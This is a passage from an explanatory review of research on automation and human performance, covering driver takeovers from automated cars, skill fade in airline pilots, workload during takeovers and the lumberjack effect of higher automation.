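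Although none of the 33 drivers crashed, there may still have been some risk of a crash. If about 9 per cent of all drivers would crash in this situation, a group of 33 would have a one-in-twenty chance of having no crashes. Even a 9 per cent crash rate would be far below the 28 per cent in the earlier experiments. The participants were also Volvo employees who knew that they might have to take over at any moment, and they met the obstacle in good conditions on a track with only one other car.

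### Warning, role or expectation

The simplest explanation, that the request warned the drivers, does not account for those using adaptive cruise control, who got no request and did not crash either. If their true crash rate had been 28 per cent, the chance of all 15 avoiding the object would have been less than 1 per cent, so people who were steering anyway evidently did not need a warning.

Like the drivers who received a request, these drivers were already steering when the object reappeared, and nothing else was going to do it for them. Drivers who had just taken over had pressed two buttons to switch off the automation and heard a voice say "Drive the car". The Level 2 drivers had been told that they too were responsible for the car, but it was still steering and had done so perfectly for half an hour, so their experience of the drive conflicted with what they had been told about their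 role.

The request therefore drew the drivers' attention to the road, gave them back the steering, and left them with no automation to wait for, all at the same time. No group in these experiments got a warning while the automation stayed on, so the effect of a warning alone is unknown. Pipkorn and colleagues expected that a warning would have made the Level 2 drivers respond earlier, but did not test this. The groups also came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

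An American experiment tried to change drivers' expectations directly, with less success. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people training that either matched or misstated what their Level 2 car could do. Drivers who had been led to expect more were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, regardless of what the car could actually do. On a test track afterwards, either the car left its lane or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one. Neither the training nor the car's ability affected how quickly drivers responded.

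This is evidence against the idea that a talk before the drive can fix the problem, though it does not show that expectation is unimportant. People may learn more from half an hour of faultless driving than from a lecture, as the classroom training in Sweden also suggests. Several of the American drivers let adaptive cruise control slow the car for the slow vehicle instead of braking themselves. Experiences like this make it harder to persuade drivers that they must act at once. Their reported trust did not change significantly after the surprise, although they then watched the road more and held the wheel more often.

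### Why the simulator results look worse

Gold and colleagues found rough driving after automation, but the Swedish experiments with takeover requests found little or none. The timing of the request may be one reason. In most simulator studies, the request and the obstacle appear together, often giving the driver seven seconds to respond. A driver coming out of automation has to use part of that time to look up and take the wheel, while a manual driver can use all of it to avoid the obstacle. On the test track, drivers looked up and took the wheel before they met the obstacle, so they faced it on almost equal terms with drivers who had been steering all along.

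This matters for Bainbridge's argument because, if automation left drivers less able to control the car, they would drive worse even when they had time to prepare. The Swedish results suggest that, after half an hour or less of automation, much of the problem is too little time to prepare. They cannot show what happens to a person who has relied on automation for years.

Speed is another possible reason. Drivers on the test track travelled at 60 to 70 km/h, while simulator studies typically use speeds above 100 km/h. A driver three seconds from a collision must brake at 3.2 metres per second squared to stop in time from 70 km/h, but at 5.6 from 120 km/h, so the test-track drivers did not need to be as precise. People may also take more care in a real car, which they can feel moving. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell how much each difference contributed.

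Other research has also found that drivers do worse when they have less time. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, cited in the takeover-request experiment, concluded that the harm from automation grows as the time budget shrinks. In 2026 Liang and colleagues concluded much the same, but added that very long time budgets can make takeovers worse again, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. In one experiment they mention, which compared takeover buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept crashes down to the level the researchers had set in advance.

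In simulators, drivers still seem to handle hazards worse with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime*, drivers started their first useful manoeuvre later with the automation on and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted on a hazard before it became urgent.

Cars on the market sometimes give far less notice than the amount that worked in Sweden. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond that quickly, so the driver would already have to be watching the road and ready to overrule the car.

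## Which skills fade when automation does the work

Most takeover experiments expose drivers to automation for half an hour or less, which is too short for their driving skills to fade. Bainbridge expected both hand-eye and cognitive skills to fade in people who watch automation for years. Airline pilots are a good group for testing this because many have flown automated aircraft for most of their careers.

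Early experiments on forgetting studied people who had stopped flying altogether. Casner and colleagues describe one from 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly. Cognitive skills got significantly worse, including recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps were done, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

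Pilots who use the autopilot every day are still supposed to check it, for instance by estimating for themselves where a descent should begin. Doing so might preserve their cognitive skills, but if they don't check it, those skills might fade much as they would during a long absence from flying.

### Flying a 747 by hand

Casner and colleagues gave 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots about five hours of simulator tests at Memphis, an airport where most had never flown. All 16 said their early training had included plenty of hand-flying without a flight director. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes for practice, but only two switched off the flight director as well.

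The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. On the arrival, each pilot had three assignments of each kind, or 48 across the group:

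| How the pilots flew the arrival | Speed errors | Altitude errors | Course errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| By hand, without either | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Pilots made about three times as many errors flying by hand as with the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They made few errors on the approach, and those who strayed from the radio beams leading to the runway noticed quickly and abandoned the landing.

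Pilots did worse on the missed approach, making speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table appear to conflict on which condition had more errors. If pilots made more errors without the flight director, they may have been missing help they were used to. If they made more errors with it, they may have had trouble combining manual control with an autothrottle that was still running.

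Casner and colleagues concluded that the hand-flying skills of the 16 pilots they tested were mostly intact, if rusty. But nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment could not measure how much skill they had lost.

### Navigating without the computer

The same pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using older equipment that points towards radio beacons on the ground. With beacons, the pilot has to notice when a leg ends and reset the equipment for the next one. All 16 had trained on beacons, but none had practised with them recently.

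| Task | Errors | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 | 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 | 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 5 | 32 |
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 0 | 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 | 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 | 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 | 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 | 16 |

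Only one of the 16 pilots flew all three phases without any of these errors. This looks worse than the rates for the separate tasks because each pilot had ten opportunities to make an error. If errors had occurred independently at the rates in the table, only about two pilots would have made none. Overall, the pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities, or 17 per cent. Counted the same way, their error rate when hand-flying the arrival was 9 to 11 per cent.

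The navigation errors were more serious than the hand-flying errors. When pilots missed an assigned altitude while hand-flying the arrival, they were typically off by 700 to 1,000 feet. When they missed one while navigating by beacon, they were off by an average of 4,686 feet, because four pilots never started a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check where they were and decide what came next.

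On a real flight, a copilot would probably have pointed out the missed descent, but the stand-in copilot was under orders not to help.

### When the instruments are wrong

Casner and colleagues also tested whether pilots could recognise a faulty instrument. They disabled the system that normally reports such failures without telling the pilots. In three separate tests, they made the pilot's own altimeter lag, skewed the pilot's own heading indicator, and blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false.

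| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning |

The pilots' main difficulty was working out what had failed and acting in time, rather than monitoring, since almost all of them noticed that something was wrong. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who did check.

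False airspeed readings, which also preceded the loss of Air France 447, caused the most trouble. The stall warning on a 747 shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the rest had between four and 13.

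Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for a new one.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. This fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7 per cent without it.

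Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the false-airspeed test (0.76). Mind-wandering could therefore predict about 31 per cent of the variation in navigation errors and 58 per cent of the variation in stall warnings (the squares of the correlations). With only 16 pilots, both correlations are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation errors and 0.42 to 0.91 for stall warnings.

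Casner and colleagues read this as a sign that pilots who stop following the flight when automation is on gradually lose the skill of following it. But they measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so they could not observe skill declining over time. Pilots whose minds wandered during the test may have missed a descent because they were distracted, even if they still had the skill. Tiredness or lack of interest in the experiment could cause both wandering thoughts and errors. Momentary distraction is a less likely explanation for the stall warning results, because the researchers measured thoughts over the whole session and did not question pilots during the failure. Another possible explanation is that weaker pilots are also less attentive. Researchers would have to follow the same pilots for years to show that inattention erodes skill.

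### Forgetting how to use the automation

Knowledge of the automation can fade too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24. Each flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 simulator.

Pilots who had been away still understood how weight and weather affect an aircraft, and they remembered the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble with the flight management computer and the autopilot's modes. They often knew what information they wanted but could not find the page that displayed it, and those away longest were more likely to engage the wrong mode. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, pilots who had been away took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act.

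These pilots had lost practice at everything, so the study provides little evidence about how automation affects people who use it daily. But operating the automation is itself a cognitive skill that needs practice, which complicates the idea that automation replaces old skills. Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away from flying. Half of the 24 pilots incorrectly programmed a holding pattern (a loop that aircraft fly while they wait), and those who flew regularly did no better at it. Lubold and colleagues suspect that how well pilots first learned such tasks also matters.

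### Pilots who had lost precision

Other researchers have found clearer losses in hand-flying. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from a short-haul airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each flew an instrument approach and then a missed approach in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Examiners rated 22 per cent of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak.

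Recent practice predicted pilots' performance to some extent, but total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed, with a correlation of 0.44. They also tended to make smaller and less frequent control movements. This pattern fits Bainbridge's example of the steam valve.

Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying practice matters more than career hand-flying experience, but tested the two by different standards. The reported probabilities match a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. If the two-sided test were used for both, recent practice would be significantly related to five of about 74 measures and career experience to six. However, the airspeed result for recent practice is still significant under the stricter test, and career experience did not predict how closely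 the aircraft kept to its path or speed.

Pilots who enjoy hand-flying may both do more of it and be better at it, so the correlation does not prove that practice made them better. Comparing fleets partly avoids this problem, because long-haul pilots land less often whether or not they enjoy hand-flying. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of pilots at a European airline. The airline rostered the pilots for the test, so keen hand-flyers could not volunteer for it.

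| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside the licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The autopilot failed near the end of a simulated night flight, and the pilots had to follow the landing beams by hand. A difference in failures as large as seven against two would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy was much clearer, as the captains' typical deviation from both beams was more than twice that of the first officers.

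Fewer landings are only one possible reason. The captains were also 20 years older and flew an Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the first officers' A320. The first officers' latest simulator training had included hand-flying, while the captains' had focused on decisions. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann addressed some of these differences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including both captains and first officers from each fleet. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice was a much stronger predictor than time since flight school or total flying hours.

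Both fleets fly highly automated aircraft, so these comparisons show what happens when pilots rarely land by hand, whatever the reason. A 1995 experiment by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, tested the effect of automation more directly. Airline pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots who were not.

### How quickly control skill fades

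None of these studies tested the same pilots before and after they lost practice. Researchers cannot easily ask airline pilots to stop flying for six months, so Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 people at Delft University of Technology to keep a simulated airliner's pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings banked left or right) on target with a sidestick. None had done the task before. Each practised for 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. The researchers then divided them into three groups and first retested them after two, three or six months.

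At the first retest, the average error had risen by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll. Training had reduced these errors by about 3.6 and 4.6 degrees, so the participants had lost roughly 5 per cent of their improvement in pitch and 13 per cent in roll. They had reached their best level in pitch sooner, and so continued practising it for longer during training. This fits Mengelkoch and colleagues' finding that well-learned control skills last.

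In the experiment by Wijlens and colleagues, the group that waited six months did not do significantly worse at its first retest than the group that waited two months. This suggests that most of the loss comes early and then slows, whereas the researchers had expected people to keep their skill at first and then lose it faster and faster. The evidence is weak, because with only 12 or 13 people in each group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment also cannot show whether the early loss happened over two months or within the first few days. In a thesis on the same experiment, *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) called for a larger study with gaps ranging from a few hours to several years.

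Lost skill came back quickly. The researchers described learning with the formula:

error after *i* runs = best level + (1 − *F*)^*i* × (starting error − best level)

*F* is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes with each run. For the group that waited six months between training and retraining, *F* for pitch was 0.065 the first time and 0.226 the second. They needed about ten runs to halve the gap in the original training, but fewer than three, or about four minutes of practice, when they returned. Roll control recovered more slowly, and one participant from another group had still not fully recovered after 25 runs.

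Regaining a skill within four minutes helps a pilot who has lost the autopilot in cruise and has time to get a feel for the aircraft, but not a driver who has ten seconds to take over. In an urgent takeover, only the first attempt counts, and the loss of skill is greatest on that attempt.

Planners would like to use such curves to schedule training. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, assumes that skill falls by a constant percentage each month and uses a 30 per cent decline in cognitive skill over four months as one input. At that rate, a pilot would fall below 80 per cent of the original skill after two and a half months. However, Leonidov attributes the 30 per cent to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and reported no such figure. A constant percentage decline also continues towards zero, whereas the Delft participants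 seemed to level off with most of their skill intact.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies of hand-flying disagree partly because they used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues counted an error at the licensing limit of one dot, well before that point, so a slightly rusty pilot could fail their test but pass Casner's.

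Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying, but they studied only 16 pilots. If the true correlation were 0.44, as Ebbatson found for airspeed, a study of that size would detect it only about 40 per cent of the time. The pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident than average.

The contrast between hand-eye and cognitive skill may be due as much to the tasks as to memory. A pilot who drifts off the landing beam sees the needle move and can correct the error straight away, but one who forgets to start a descent sees nothing change because the aircraft stays at the same height. Even if both skills faded equally, navigation errors would grow larger before anyone noticed them.

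On balance, hand-eye skill fades without recent practice, but this usually makes flying less precise, and an experienced pilot is unlikely to forget how to fly. When cognitive skill fails, a pilot may leave out a step or follow a false instrument. Bainbridge was right to expect both kinds of loss, but for pilots the cognitive kind is probably more dangerous than the manual kind illustrated by the oscillating valve, because a missed descent or a misread airspeed is a larger error than a wobbly approach. The two can also combine, since a pilot who has to concentrate on holding the aircraft steady has less attention left for working out what is wrong.

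### Skills that were never there

Poor performance alone does not show that a skill has faded, because the person may never have had it. Beacon navigation is the strongest case of fading in the 747 experiment, since all 16 pilots had trained in it and none had kept it up. The false-airspeed test is weaker evidence, because some of the pilots may never have learned to handle such a problem. Three of the 16 had received little early training in puzzling instrument readings, and others may have practised only a handful of standard failures.

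Studies that compare pilots with a fixed standard also cannot show for certain that skills have faded. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. They had presumably met that standard once, which suggests that their skills had faded, but they may have passed on a good day without having mastered the manoeuvres.

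More recently, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reported an analysis at one large airline, which found that 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively, pushing it back and forth, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. These pilots may have forgotten the correct technique or learned the wrong one, and the figure alone does not show which.

The distinction will matter more as pilots who learned on older aircraft retire. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying depends on pilots having learned it thoroughly, and might not hold if airlines cut that training. Haslbeck and colleagues reported that the required hours of manual training were already shrinking with each new type of aircraft. Yet the young first officers in their study, only four and a half years out of flight school, flew more accurately than the captains.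 Pilots who have flown only automated aircraft throughout their careers can evidently still fly well by hand, provided they learn it well and land often.

### What drivers might lose

Most drivers have never practised an emergency swerve or braked as hard as the car can manage, so they don't have those skills to lose to automation. If such a driver handles a sudden takeover badly, they might have done just as badly in the same emergency in an ordinary car.

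Driving skills can also lapse without automation. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment with real cars, from which Duncan, Williams and Brown concluded that even an average, experienced motorist may no longer be adequate at skills they once mastered. Ordinary driving maintains the skills it uses but may do little to maintain others.

The flying studies suggest that steering and braking skills should fade slowly with regular use of automation, because they are hand-eye skills that most drivers have practised for thousands of hours. Many users of Level 2 cars also keep practising. The drivers in Russell and colleagues' study automated both steering and speed on only about a third of their miles. They resemble short-haul pilots, who regularly get to land. Somebody who let a Level 3 car do nearly all the driving would be more like a long-haul pilot, who lands less often.

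The skill of anticipating hazards is more likely to fade, because it depends on keeping track of the traffic and predicting what others will do. Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car properly still practise this, as pilots do by checking the flight management computer's work. Drivers lose that practice when they look away, which Level 3 permits for the whole motorway journey. This prediction is based on pilots, who differ from drivers in their training, how often they take over and how fast they have to act.

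Testing whether regular use of automation erodes driving skill would take months. Researchers would measure how well people drive manually, give half of them automation to use regularly, and test everybody again with the automation off. They would need to assign the cars at random, since people who choose automation may already dislike driving or do less of it. They would also have to separate skill from habit, because a driver who has got used to reading messages on the motorway may keep doing so in manual mode and miss a hazard that they could still recognise if they looked.

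Skill loss needs to be tested separately in new drivers. Somebody who has driven for 20 years before buying an automated car has a well-learned skill to fall back on. A teenager whose first car steers itself on the motorway may get very little practice at judging gaps or merging at speed, and so may have much less skill to lose or recover.

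## Workload before and during a takeover

Drivers who have kept all their skills still need enough spare attention to use them. Bainbridge therefore wanted the person taking over to be less loaded than average as well as more skilled. This requirement makes more sense if it refers to the person's other tasks, which compete with the takeover for attention. Keeping total workload below average is almost impossible, because the takeover itself adds work. Someone who was reading must put the book away, look at the traffic, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

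It is also unclear when workload should be low. It can be too low before a takeover and too high during it. A driver may have almost nothing to do for an hour and then far too much for five seconds, and the average over the whole drive would still look comfortable.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people. Many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Others give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and count the correct answers. Researchers may also record physical signs of effort.

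| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How demanding the situation felt | Short peaks, because people usually give one rating for a whole drive or event |
| Secondary task | Attention left over from the main task | The load that the secondary task adds |
| Heart rate, skin conductance or blood oxygen in the brain | Bodily changes that often accompany effort | Whether effort, fear or movement caused the change |

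All these methods measure workload better over a long drive than during a takeover that lasts a few seconds. A driver who has narrowly avoided a crash may rate the event by how frightening it was. Skin conductance takes a second or more to respond, and researchers need a run of heartbeats to calculate how much the intervals between them vary.

A secondary task may also change the driving that researchers want to study. Young and Stanton (2007) examined this problem in a simulator study, *Miles away*. In an emergency, most drivers would stop responding to the secondary task. Their scores would show that they had no attention to spare, but not how overloaded they were. Researchers therefore know much more about workload before a takeover than during one.

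### What a takeover adds

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) treats a Level 3 takeover as a switch between tasks. The driver may first have to free their hands. Shi and Bengler use Rubinstein and colleagues' 2001 model for the mental part of the switch. The driver changes goal, say from finishing an email to driving safely, and recalls the rules of the new task. The driver also has to identify what is on the road, select a response and make the movement.

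Drivers can start some of the work of a takeover before the request comes. A driver who is listening to music can already be watching the traffic, but one who is playing Tetris cannot. Activities can therefore add very different amounts of work to a takeover, depending on whether they occupy the eyes and hands.

Time pressure turns these steps into overload. One simple way to express load is:

load = time the tasks need ÷ time available

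Suppose a driver needs one second to put down a phone, three to find out what is happening, one to choose a manoeuvre, two to carry it out and one to read a dashboard warning. These invented times add up to eight seconds. The load is 80 per cent with a ten-second time budget and 160 per cent with a five-second one.

The driver with five seconds can save one second by putting down the phone while looking up at the road, and another by ignoring the dashboard warning. The remaining work takes six seconds, so the driver has to choose a manoeuvre while still looking around, or look around less. In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds checked their mirrors less than those with seven.

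A driver can easily overlap two steps of a takeover only when they use different resources. Reading a warning and checking a mirror both need the eyes, so the driver has to do one after the other. The driver can choose a lane while still looking, but may commit to it before seeing a car there.

Alarms add to the work because a person has to notice, interpret and sometimes silence them. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse operators. One fault can set off several alarms that look like separate problems, as happened on the 737 MAX. Checking a computer's advice also takes time, even when the advice is good. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and had the extra job of checking the computer.

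### When there is too little to do

Early simulator results suggested that having little to do before a takeover does not ensure that a driver is ready for it. Young and Stanton (1997) reported in *Automotive automation* that automation reduced drivers' workload, but that a significant proportion of them could not effectively take back control when it failed.

*Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002) proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. Suppose a driver normally has 100 units of attention and a sudden takeover needs 60. The driver can manage that load of 60 per cent. But if an hour of undemanding automation had reduced the driver's capacity to 50 units, the same takeover would produce a load of 120 per cent and overload the driver.

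Young and Stanton put drivers in a simulator with different amounts of automation. When drivers had attention to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the figures. With more automation, drivers gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the figures. Young and Stanton took this as a sign that the drivers' capacity for attention had shrunk.

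Alternatively, drivers with plenty of time may not have hurried when looking at the figures, much as people take longer to resume control when they have more time. They might have worked faster if they had needed to. The measure also comes from a side task, so it cannot show whether these drivers would have handled an emergency worse.

Later evidence on takeover time does not fit a simple version of the theory. Shi and Bengler pooled 12 studies that compared drivers doing an active task with drivers who were only monitoring. The monitoring drivers had less to do but took over faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or about one second if takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

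This result does not rule out shrinking attention, because the idle drivers may have had less capacity but fewer steps to complete. The busy drivers often had to look up or put something down. Shi and Bengler also warn that they analysed only takeover time, so the idle drivers may have taken over faster but not better.

Drowsy drivers provide better evidence that too little activity can be harmful. In the experiments collected by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who had their eyes closed took over more than a second later than alert drivers with no other task. A short experiment can easily miss this danger because a volunteer who has been idle for ten minutes is probably still awake. But sleepiness differs from a loss of capacity in an alert driver, and evidence of one does not prove the other.

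People also turn to other tasks when driving demands little. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, concluded that drivers' awareness of the situation becomes worse than in manual driving if they do so. Highly automated driving makes it easier to do other tasks than adaptive cruise control does, because adaptive cruise control still requires attention to the road. A driver with almost no workload from driving may therefore have a high total workload from another task, such as email.

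Supervising a Level 2 car can take effort, so researchers can't assume that a driver is underloaded just because the car is steering. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of workload under partial automation, while others found levels similar to manual driving.

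### Mental load against the type of hazard

To separate mental load from the need to free the hands, researchers can give drivers tasks that use neither hands nor eyes. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, did this with 38 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, the drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or had no extra task. In the memory task, they listened to a series of items and compared each with the one two places earlier. They then heard a spoken request to take over because a pedestrian had entered the road or a crashed vehicle was blocking a lane.

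The hazard affected the length of the manoeuvre much more than the extra task did. Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared, which is different from the takeover time. With no extra task, it averaged 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. Conversation shortened the pedestrian manoeuvre by 0.4 seconds and the memory task lengthened it by 0.05 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant.

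The study cannot rule out a helpful or harmful effect of mental load. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the memory task runs from about 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too coarsely to detect a delay of a few tenths of a second.

The two hazards are also hard to compare. The pedestrian hazard consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed vehicle. The hazards differed in urgency and in the response they called for. Stopping for someone standing in the road naturally takes longer than steering around a wreck, so a longer manoeuvre is not necessarily a worse one.

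More surprisingly, drivers who had no extra task rated their mental demand higher after the pedestrian event (3.9 on average) than those who had done the memory task (2.7). Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare hazard is itself a strain, and that a structured task gave drivers something to focus on. They also raise the possibility that participants neglected the extra task and watched the road.

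The skin measurements are probably not good evidence that doing nothing was a strain. Participants had an average of 4.9 bursts of skin conductance with no extra task and 2.0 with the memory task, but the rates per minute were 3.3 and 2.7, which did not differ significantly. Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that the periods without a task lasted about twice as long, which would explain most of the difference in counts.

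Blood oxygen in the front of the brain was also lower in some conditions with an extra task. Azimi and colleagues first attribute this to driving and the extra task competing for the brain's resources, which would mean a high load. They later treat it as a sign that the extra task made waiting less demanding. The oxygen measurement alone cannot show which explanation is right.

These physiological measures mostly describe the period before the takeover. The heart-rate analysis, for example, used only the middle of each automated drive and left out the last five seconds. The experiment therefore suggests that moderate mental load beforehand does not necessarily impair the manoeuvre, at least when the driver's eyes and hands are free. It provides little evidence about the drivers' workload during the takeover.

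Azimi and colleagues propose that future cars could give drivers a light, structured task instead of leaving them to monitor the automation. The task might help drivers stay awake, but their experiment did not show that it made takeovers safer.

### More automation and harder failures

How much the automation does may affect both workload and performance. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. Its degree of automation is higher if it does more of a given step or takes on later steps.

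For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and also ranked people's results. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
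| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation helped people while it was working but left them worse off when it stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for workload was weaker than the others and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two of the 12 studies found a strong effect in the opposite direction, so automation does not always make work feel easier.

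The trade-off seemed much worse when automation chose actions as well as interpreting information. In those comparisons, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the studies appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the figure is much less certain than its size suggests. People who still choose the action themselves may stay more aware of the situation.

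The meta-analysis also has little data on workload after automation fails, which is what matters most for Bainbridge's premise. Its workload ratings mainly describe automation that was working. Only three studies measured secondary-task performance after a failure, and they found no overall link between it and the degree of automation. Lower workload before a failure was associated with worse performance afterwards, but the studies cannot show that overload was the cause.

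### A nuclear control room without the trade-off

Most participants in those experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and neither their workload nor their performance after failures changed in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

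Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that nobody can reliably predict from laboratory tasks how a complex plant will behave. If they are right, more experiments with students would not settle how a nuclear crew will respond.

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The automation helped crews follow procedures for a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in that system did not close. More automation of this kind could reasonably help a crew deal with a broken valve. A proper test would have made the automation disappear or give wrong instructions.

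They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and that, with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect an effect. They criticized the awareness test, in which crews identified the important readings, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings of being out of touch with the plant did follow the predicted pattern.

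More automation can reduce a pilot's workload in an emergency if it keeps working, but increase it if it fails. If an engine fails and the autopilot keeps flying, the pilot has more time to diagnose the engine. If the autopilot fails as well, the pilot has to fly and diagnose at the same time.

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), another study in a realistic setting, fits this distinction. It found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both disruption and normal operation. This is good evidence that automation can help in a difficult period, but the automation may still be working during a disruption.

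Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. The nuclear experiment shows that designers should not expect more automation to make every emergency harder. It provides much less evidence about forced takeovers, in which the person loses the automation's help just as their workload increases.

### Startle and surprise

Workload also depends on whether the person expected the event. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The person blinks, their muscles tense and their heart speeds up before they have time to think. Surprise is the response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can last until they find an explanation that fits.

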